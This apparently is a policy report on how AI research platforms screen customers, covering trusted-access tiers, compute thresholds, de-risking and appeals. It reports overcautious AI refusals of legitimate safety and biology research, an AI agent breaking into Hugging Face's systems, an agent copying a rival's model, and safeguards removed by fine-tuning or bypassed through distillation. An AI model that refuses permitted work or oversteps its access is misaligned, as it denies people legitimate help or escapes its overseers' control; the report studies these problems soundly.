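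Providers often treat institutional affiliation as evidence that someone is trustworthy. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires a verifiable organisational affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf and a purpose that fits its mission. An independent researcher can't meet the first condition, and many students probably can't meet the second. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that offer researchers AI models or computing and found that five accept only certain types of institution.

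Belonging to an institution can also cause delays. Lavinda had been awarded a 25-seat AI workspace for a research team at a US university, whose policy required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI products. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data, and eighteen days later the university had sent only an automated ticket. A single GPU could have run ten 40-hour experiments in sequence in that time. This is one researcher's account of one university, so it doesn't show how common such delays are.

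Individual complaints about identity checks are even weaker evidence. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a forum user says a scanner accepted their identity document but OpenAI still refused access, without giving a reason or allowing another attempt. OpenAI says verification is only one part of eligibility. Another thread, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, contains objections to handing over biometric data and to a limit of one verification per document every 90 days. That limit would be awkward for a freelancer who manages accounts for several clients. Neither thread shows how many people have these problems.

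### Foreign nationals

The June directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. As a result, Americans also lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

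The best evidence on whether suspicion discourages research comes from the China Initiative, an earlier and harsher policy than customer screening. The US Justice Department launched it in 2018 to combat economic espionage, and it led to investigations of scientists with links to China. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tracked scientists' moves through the affiliations on 2.3 million papers and surveyed scientists of Chinese origin in the United States. According to a summary by Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, departures rose by 75% after the initiative began, and two thirds of those who left went to China. In the survey, 61% had considered leaving the country and 45% were avoiding applying for federal grants.

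These figures probably overstate the effect of screening by a research platform, because a criminal investigation is much more frightening than an identity check. The comparison of departures before and after 2018 also can't separate the initiative's effect from that of other changes. Even so, the survey shows that suspicion can affect people who are never investigated. A platform that put extra questions mainly to Chinese customers might lose some of them before it refused any jobs.

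### Safety researchers who build flawed models

Researchers have to train a deceptive model before they can test whether an audit can detect one. Egler and colleagues had to create eight harmful fine-tuning jobs for their auditor to find. A research platform with an effective check would have stopped their experiment.

Some models already refuse safety research tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models in simulated research jobs at an AI company. Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused tasks such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself. GPT-5 and the older Opus 4.1 refused far less often.

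The same problem appeared in the team's own work at the UK AI Security Institute. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format text that described the test scenarios. When a researcher wanted to edit transcripts to make a test look real to models, Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after the researcher wrote a file of answers justifying the project, and the early Opus 4.5 refused even then. Souly and colleagues describe these incidents as rare.

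Later models may be better at this. Cassel and colleagues rated their experiments by how much a refusal would harm safety research. In the two settings where a refusal would do the most harm, four of the five models never refused or changed the task, and the fifth, Kimi, refused less than 1% of the time. Claude always refused to train a model to report contentment, but the team didn't consider that experiment especially valuable for safety.

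In one experiment, called the Distress Rig, Claude's refusal rate rose from 15–17% to 51% when the user said the request was not for research. A hobbyist who admits to being curious may therefore get less help than someone who falsely claims to be a researcher.

Models differ widely in how often they refuse biologists' requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein design prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Some refusals were appropriate, because the prompts included work on dangerous pathogens and toxins. However, Opus 4.7 was much worse than its predecessors at distinguishing risky prompts from benign ones, and no better at detecting the risky ones. A refusal is especially disruptive in an automated project because it can stop every later step.

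Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, even with the looser biology safeguards it introduced that month. The company had chosen to launch the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use it sooner.

### Open-model developers and small platforms

The evidence for these two groups is mostly assertion. Open-model developers object that limits on frontier work cover the techniques they need, and the research firm SemiAnalysis said Fable 5 was degrading its work on running models efficiently, according to The Next Web (2026). Nobody appears to have measured how many open projects such limits have delayed or prevented.

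Open developers do have one clear disadvantage. A platform worried about misuse may offer to keep a trained model on its own servers, where it can monitor the model and withdraw access. Many companies find this acceptable, but it defeats the purpose of a project meant to produce a model that anyone can download.

Small platforms complain about fixed costs, which they have to spread over fewer customers. The government's low estimate for its proposed customer identification rule implies that each provider would spend about $6,400 a year to learn the rule and to write, update and certify an identification program. That would be $32 per customer for a platform with 200 customers and 13 cents for one with 50,000. An expense of $6,400 a year probably won't put a company that rents GPUs out of business. Lawyers and staff to review flagged jobs could cost much more, though no small research platform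 seems to have published what it spends.

### When it is cheaper to refuse everyone

The cost of checking each customer may have a worse effect, because a platform can avoid it by refusing the customer. Suppose a foreign customer pays $100 for a single experiment, and the platform earns a 20% margin (an invented figure), or $20. The government estimated that checking a new account would cost about $39, so the platform would lose money on the customer and might stop accepting customers from abroad.

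Banks call this de-risking. Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* describes a 2023 US Treasury strategy that defines it as making "wholesale, indiscriminate decisions about broad categories of customers" instead of assessing risks individually. The strategy focuses on smaller money-transfer businesses, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that bring in little business. The Treasury called profitability the main reason banks drop these customers. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, thinks the Treasury played down the role of compliance costs and fear of enforcement.

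Such decisions can be very common. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that 80% (±11 percentage points) of banks along the US-Mexico border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. In 2016, branches there filed 2.5 times as many suspicious-activity reports as branches in other high-risk counties, so some closures may have been sensible.

Preliminary findings from the OCC, the regulator of national banks, suggest that large banks restricted services to whole sectors between 2020 and 2023, in some cases by requiring extra review and approval (OCC, 2025). The OCC did this study after a presidential order against "debanking", so it had a political reason to look for such restrictions.

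Honest customers notice the effects. ACAMS Today reports a survey in which two thirds of American non-profits working abroad had trouble with financial services, and 15% had it constantly or regularly. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, and some took months. In emerging Europe, companies also exported less and employed fewer people after their local banks lost accounts with global banks. It is disputed how far anti-money-laundering rules caused the banks to lose those accounts, because global banks also drop partners for ordinary commercial reasons.

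Research platforms could easily make similar decisions. A university in a country with weak company records might be expensive to check and spend very little on the platform. The platform could turn it away for that reason, without suspecting it of anything.

### Showing unpublished ideas to a possible competitor

A customer usually has to explain a flagged job to get it approved, and the most original ideas may need the fullest explanations because their code is the least familiar. Suppose a start-up has found a way to train a language model with half the usual computing power. The platform's check flags the unfamiliar code, and a reviewer asks what it does and why it should work.

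Machine learning researchers are the people best qualified to judge a customer's explanation of its research, and the platform may employ them to build its own models. Even if nobody steals the idea, a reviewer can't forget having seen it. The platform also has a record of which experiments failed, which could save a competitor months of work.

The conflict of interest affects screening decisions as well as confidentiality. A platform that develops models could call a rival's project risky for commercial reasons, and the rival would find this hard to prove. The platform could also misjudge the project in good faith, because it may mistake a threat to its lead for a threat to safety. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that controlled access protects a laboratory's revenue and usage data whether or not it improves security, so the laboratory may restrict access more than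 is good for society.

There appears to be no public case of a platform copying a customer's research from its screening records. This is only mildly reassuring, because a customer could rarely tell copying from independent discovery. A platform can reduce the risk by separating reviewers from its research teams, or by paying an outside expert to examine disputed jobs. But outside experts also have careers and competing interests, particularly in a small field.

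Customers who own enough hardware can avoid the problem by keeping the work in-house. Hugging Face had to do this in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house.

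### Do bad actors simply go elsewhere?

Critics argue that screening burdens honest users, while bad actors can avoid it by downloading an open model and running it on privately owned chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) supports part of this argument by noting that people can remove an open model's safeguards through fine-tuning with very little computing.

In the Hugging Face case, safeguards blocked the defenders but not the attacker, which is good evidence of the burden on honest users. The case is poor evidence that bad actors switch to open models, because OpenAI's later investigation, which Commey summarises, found that one of OpenAI's own internal research models, running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible.

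The June directive is a better example of a restriction that withheld little. The government imposed it after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write an exploit. Anthropic then found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic wanted the directive lifted, so it had an interest in this result.

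Defenders of screening reply that alternatives differ in cost, speed and scale. The evidence on cost is mixed. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run its largest open model, Kimi K3, which would cost $160 an hour at $2.50 per accelerator. But some open models are much cheaper to use than closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the cost of one long hacking exercise at $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, based on advertised prices.

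Speed is a better argument. The institute found that leading open models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The efficiency of the best models at choosing experiments, as TasteVal measures it, has been doubling about every three months. If the same lag applied to research, a developer limited to open models would be behind by a factor of

$$2^{4/3} \approx 2.5 \quad \text{to} \quad 2^{7/3} \approx 5$$

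This is only a rough guide, because the lag was measured on cybersecurity tests and has shrunk since 2025, when it was six to ten months. If it keeps shrinking, screening will delay people less.

Screening is most useful for large training runs, because very few people own the 760 H100s needed to reach the export rule's threshold. Many people own a GPU that can fine-tune a small model, so refusing a one-dollar job on a platform does little to stop someone who knows how to do it at home.

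The behaviour of Chinese developers also suggests that alternatives are imperfect. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax build strong open models themselves, yet Anthropic says they ran large campaigns to distil Claude. They would hardly have done so if open models had worked just as well for the purpose. The campaigns also show that determined companies can get past the checks, so the delay may be short.

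Commey's model gives a way to ask whom a restriction delays. If a group finds a substitute at a rate of *λ* per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is

$$e^{-\lambda t}$$

Commey assumes, for illustration, that sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year and that the many defenders who lack special access do so at a rate of 0.70. Nobody has measured the real rates. Under these assumptions, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute after one year, so the restriction would hold back the defenders more.

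Commey's model also includes opportunists, who would misuse a capability if it were easy to get but won't work hard to find another route. The rate at which they find one is close to zero, so a restriction can stop nearly all of them. The model concerns the release of model weights, but the reasoning applies even more directly to automated research platforms, because the agent supplies skills that an opportunist lacks. Someone who can't write a training script gains little from downloading an open model, although open-source agents such as ml-intern are beginning to remove that obstacle too.

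## Which checks fit which customers and experiments?

Screening burdens many honest researchers and stops only some bad actors, so a platform has to decide how closely to check each job. It could check only what sanctions and export law require, check more closely as experiments become larger or riskier, or refuse the most capable uses until a government or another outside body approves them.

### Doing only what the law requires

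One argument for the legal minimum is that a platform that refuses lawful work limits what other people can research, and it may compete with the people it refuses. Simon Willison took this side on frontier development work, writing that Anthropic should stop refusing it altogether.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, because the model lacks the context that makes its output harmful. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell marketing from phishing, but an email provider can check who is sending the message and to how many people. Narayanan and Kapoor weren't writing about research platforms, but by their argument a platform could train the model and rely on email providers, banks and DNA suppliers to stop the misuse.

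Running only the legally required checks still takes work, because sanctions apply even to a $100 experiment, export controls can depend on who owns the customer, and the exemption for recommender systems depends on what each job trains.

The argument is weakest where downstream defences are poor. If a model helps someone alter a virus, the next defence may be a DNA supplier. When Edison and colleagues ordered DNA fragments from 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them.

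### Checks that grow with the amount of computing

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) give a detailed design for scaling checks to how much computing a customer uses. They wanted the US government to make computing providers investigate the few customers who use enough to train a frontier model, with little or no burden on everyone else.

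Their threshold is a total number of operations, which providers can calculate from the chip-hours they bill. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, then revising the figure regularly. OpenAI never published that amount, but Epoch AI has estimated it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the threshold would be

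$$\frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{1.44 \times 10^{18}} \approx 14 \text{ million GPU-hours}$$

That is as much computing as 350,000 TasteVal attempts. Providers would set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached 100% without completing the identity checks would lose access.

| Share of the threshold | GPU-hours used | Time taken by a customer with 1,000 H100s |
|---:|---:|---:|
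| 50% | 7 million | 9.5 months |
| 80% | 11 million | 15 months |
| 100% | 14 million | 19 months |

In practice a provider would notice this customer much earlier. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, 1,000 H100s cost about $22 million a year, and Egan and Heim point out that customers usually negotiate purchases of that size with a sales team.

Above the threshold, the provider would collect more than the customer identification rule proposed in 2024 would require. Egan and Heim's list includes a company's directors and board members, and its owners' dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. The customer would also describe the work's purpose in general terms. The provider would keep records of the computing it granted or denied, and watch for changes, such as when a customer who planned to run a finished model now seems to be training one.

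Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the provider would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile to the government. Warning signs might include being on a sanctions list, strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more computing than leading models need. A report would not always lead to a refusal. Egan and Heim wanted a licence requirement for companies on the Entity List but opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They argued that rented computing, unlike an exported chip, can be cut off at any time.

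Egan and Heim expected evasion because banks had experienced it. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their deposits to stay below that amount. A customer could similarly split a training project among providers. Egan and Heim suggested that providers compare customers using private set intersection, which shows two companies only the entries their lists have in common. They also wanted official guidance on whether competition law allows this.

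### What has changed since 2023

President Biden adopted a similar idea in Executive Order 14110, but the resulting requirement to report training runs never took effect. Egan and Heim had also hoped that the new US database of company owners would make it easier to identify who owns shell companies, but the database now excludes domestic companies.

The November 2026 export rule covers part of the gap they identified. It is stricter than their proposal in one respect, because it isn't limited to companies on the Entity List. It can also apply on the first day of a contract, because it doesn't depend on how much computation a customer has already used.

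Training has become more efficient as well. DeepSeek's V3 needed a fifth of the 14 million GPU-hours above, so its developers would not have triggered the first warning. Egan and Heim foresaw that efficiency gains might require a lower threshold, though lowering it would also cover more ordinary customers. They deliberately left small but dangerous models to other safeguards.

A research platform would therefore have to scale its checks with risk as well as with the amount of computing. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) states this principle for hacking tools, saying that vetting should be stronger "the more powerful or permissive the capability". It proposes basing access on the customer's identity, intended use and security, and on the value of the work to defenders. These criteria are harder to measure than GPU-hours and leave the company more discretion.

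Egan and Heim wanted providers to confirm that whoever buys computing is a genuine legal entity, in case an AI system tried to acquire computing for itself. This was a minor point in their paper, but it has become more relevant because agents now routinely launch training jobs. A platform should therefore be able to connect each job to a person or company responsible for it.

### Approval before the most capable uses

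Supporters of prior approval think some decisions are too important to leave to a company that profits from saying yes. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. Egan and Heim report that Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI start-up Inflection, proposed selling the most advanced US chips only to buyers who accept minimum standards.

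A licence for developers wouldn't determine which customers a research platform should serve. The Remote Access Security Act comes closer, because the licences it would allow depend on both the customer and the use, but it doesn't cover a US customer with a dangerous project.

The government already has some say over who may use particular models. Its June directive required foreign users to have a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, though some organisations in a closed cybersecurity programme could still use an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic later offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organisations. It was coordinating with the government to admit others, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*.

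The main objection, found in OpenAI's 2026 plan, is that attackers won't wait for approval, so limiting powerful tools to a few partners may leave most defenders without them. Broad rules can also misfire badly, as the June directive did when Americans lost access too. An outside body with expert staff and firm deadlines might do better, but none exists for machine learning experiments.

### Trusted access in practice

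Tiered access gives more capability to customers who pass stronger checks. The closest real test of it has been with cybersecurity companies, whose work ordinary safeguards were blocking. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates.

OpenAI's programme, first called Trusted Access for Cyber and now Daybreak, has two tiers. Anthropic runs a similar programme with three, which it introduced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

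| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Malware analysis, code review, incident response | None published |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security testing and vulnerability research | None published |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Two days |
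| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | None |

Higher tiers require more evidence from applicants. For Blue access, an individual must have a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists several ways to qualify for Red Team Access. For example, a small testing firm with no industry accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and supplies a recent test report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, so the top tier combines tiered access with prior approval.

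Red access unlocks far more than Blue access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of requests for advanced hacking help. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, which removes the filters around the model but doesn't change what the model was trained to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model that OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only with Red access, answered 95.0%.

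The test shows that even if a platform approves a researcher and switches off its own classifier, the agent's model may still refuse the researcher's requests. It doesn't show how much Blue access helps with everyday defensive work, because OpenAI chose difficult requests and the test measures only whether a model answers.

By OpenAI's figures, its cyber access programme has grown rapidly. In April, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that by September it had thousands of users across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it refused, so outsiders can't calculate an approval rate. There is also no published count of approved customers who later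 misused their access. OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Rejected applicants have few options. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page ruled out retries and appeals. In the later version, OpenAI says an applicant may get another attempt, but support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets applicants reapply after seven days. Those who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait for a decision on a higher one.

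People have also lost access because of OpenAI's own mistakes. In August it removed some individuals from Blue after correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a forum user who had been approved for over a month says the new check found them ineligible. OpenAI didn't explain whether the fault had let in people it should have refused, so the user's first approval may have been a mistake.

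### Can a platform pass trusted access on?

A research platform that gets approval can't simply share it with its customers. OpenAI doesn't let Daybreak customers extend their access to outside users. Anthropic accepts applications for some security services, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model, which is roughly what customers do when they give a research agent a goal.

Anthropic also lets customers of some outside platforms ask the platform for an enrolment link, verify themselves with Anthropic and switch on their own access there. This seems a good arrangement for research platforms generally, because the model provider checks the person who will use the capability and the platform doesn't have to vouch for everyone.

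Biology programmes focus on institutions. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* terms, an approved organisation may use the models only for the work in its application. It must also name someone to oversee access and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers about research that could have harmful uses, but still blocks help with weapons. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that the company has enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme, but does not give their number.

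There doesn't seem to be an equivalent for machine learning research. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program* describes free credits for people who study AI safety, but recipients aren't exempt from the usage policy and don't get access to non-public models. The program therefore wouldn't help a group whose agent refuses to build a deceptive model the group needs.

### Five cases

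The three approaches recommend different things for different customers, and sometimes the same thing for different reasons.

| Case | Legal minimum | Checks that grow with computing and risk | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An anonymous user tunes a small image classifier | Run it after checking payment and location for sanctions problems | Run it, because the job is small and the risk is low | No approval needed |
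| A university group trains a deceptive model for study | Run it once the university passes sanctions checks | Confirm who leads the project and agree where the weights will go | Needed only if the base model is near the frontier |
| A biotechnology firm fine-tunes a protein model on virus data | Run it unless there are signs of a weapons purpose | Verify the firm's biosafety controls and hold the weights until an expert reviews them | Wait for a biosecurity body to approve the project |
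| A start-up with a Chinese ultimate parent wants 1,000 GPUs for pretraining experiments | Get a licence if the GPUs are abroad and exceed the export threshold | Trace the owners, ask about the purpose, report the customer and monitor use | Wait for government approval, wherever the GPUs are |
| A trusted customer's agent begins copying a rival's model | Sanctions and export law don't require action, but a contract may | Pause the job and ask whether the rival gave permission | Stop, because the work has left its approved scope |

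All three would allow the image classifier. Complete anonymity is still a problem, because a platform can't check an anonymous customer against a sanctions list. Asking for a payment card and a rough location would be proportionate for a job like this, though it won't catch everyone.

The deceptive model is nearly as easy to assess if it is small. The platform mainly needs to establish whether the model could do harm outside the laboratory, and a small model that lies in a contrived test is of little use to an attacker. A more capable model would justify keeping the weights on the platform.

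The approaches differ most on the virus project. Egan and Heim's threshold would miss it because it needs very little computing. People who favour the legal minimum must believe either that the model adds little to what the firm could get elsewhere or that later defences will work. Supporters of prior approval doubt both. Nobody can settle this from the firm's identity, so the useful facts to collect are what the base model could already do and what the new data adds. The disagreement is also about values, because people differ on how many vaccine projects they would delay to prevent one catastrophe.

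A thousand H100s exceed the export threshold, but a platform that did only what the law requires could probably still rent them to the start-up if they were in a data centre in the United States. Egan and Heim would want the start-up reported and monitored. They argue that a provider can switch off the computing, but the start-up would keep any model it had already downloaded. The underlying dispute is whether supervised access keeps Chinese developers dependent on American computing or helps them catch up.

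Earlier checks help little in the copying case, because the customer passed them honestly and may not know what the agent is doing. Under all three approaches, the platform would probably stop the job eventually, since its own contract with the model provider is at risk, but the timing would differ. A platform that looks only for breaches of sanctions and export law might learn of the copying from the rival's complaint, while one that compares each job with its approved purpose could pause it within hours. Trusted status should therefore affect what a customer may request, but it should not exempt running jobs from monitoring.

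### Reasons, appeals and audits

Any approach that goes beyond the legal minimum gives someone the power to refuse lawful research. Proposals for limiting this power come mostly from other fields. Civil society groups first published the Santa Clara Principles in 2018 for companies that moderate online content. Under the principles, these companies should publish figures on their decisions, explain each decision to the user and let the user appeal to someone who wasn't involved in it.

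Companies worry that explaining a screening decision teaches people how to evade the checks. A platform can reduce that risk by naming the category of the problem, such as an unverified owner or a dataset that needs review, but not the signal that triggered the decision. Anthropic already publishes a description of the evidence it wants from each type of security team, which helps honest applicants before they apply.

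**Appeals.** A second reviewer should be able to change the result, which OpenAI's support staff can't do for Daybreak. The deadline also matters, because a firm with a large contract can tolerate a two-week appeal, but a student with a $100 experiment will probably have given up by then.

Monitoring requires storing records that contain unpublished research. In Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system, business customers store the monitored data on cloud systems they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. This protects confidential work well, but it would be a poor check on a customer whose management is responsible for the misuse. A research platform might use this system for ordinary projects and require its own review, or an independent one, for the riskiest projects.

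**Outside audit.** Written rules may achieve little if nobody enforces them. Egan and Heim report that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. For computing providers, they suggest government spot checks, penalties, and rewards for whistleblowers. With a research platform's consent, an auditor could also apply for access under false identities and submit test experiments that the platform should refuse.

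**Published error rates.** The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires many online services to publish indicators of accuracy and error for automated content moderation, though it's unclear whether refusing a training job counts as moderation. A research platform could publish how many jobs it flagged, how many of those it later allowed, how long customers waited and how many appeals succeeded. These figures would still miss the harmful jobs that nobody noticed, which is why the auditor's tests are needed as well. Even a perfect score would need careful reading. If an auditor sends 100 false applicants and the platform stops every one, the true share *p* that gets through could still be as high as about 3%, because

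$$(1 - p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad \text{when} \quad p \approx 0.03$$

A platform that lets through 3% of false applicants would still pass a test of this size about one time in twenty.
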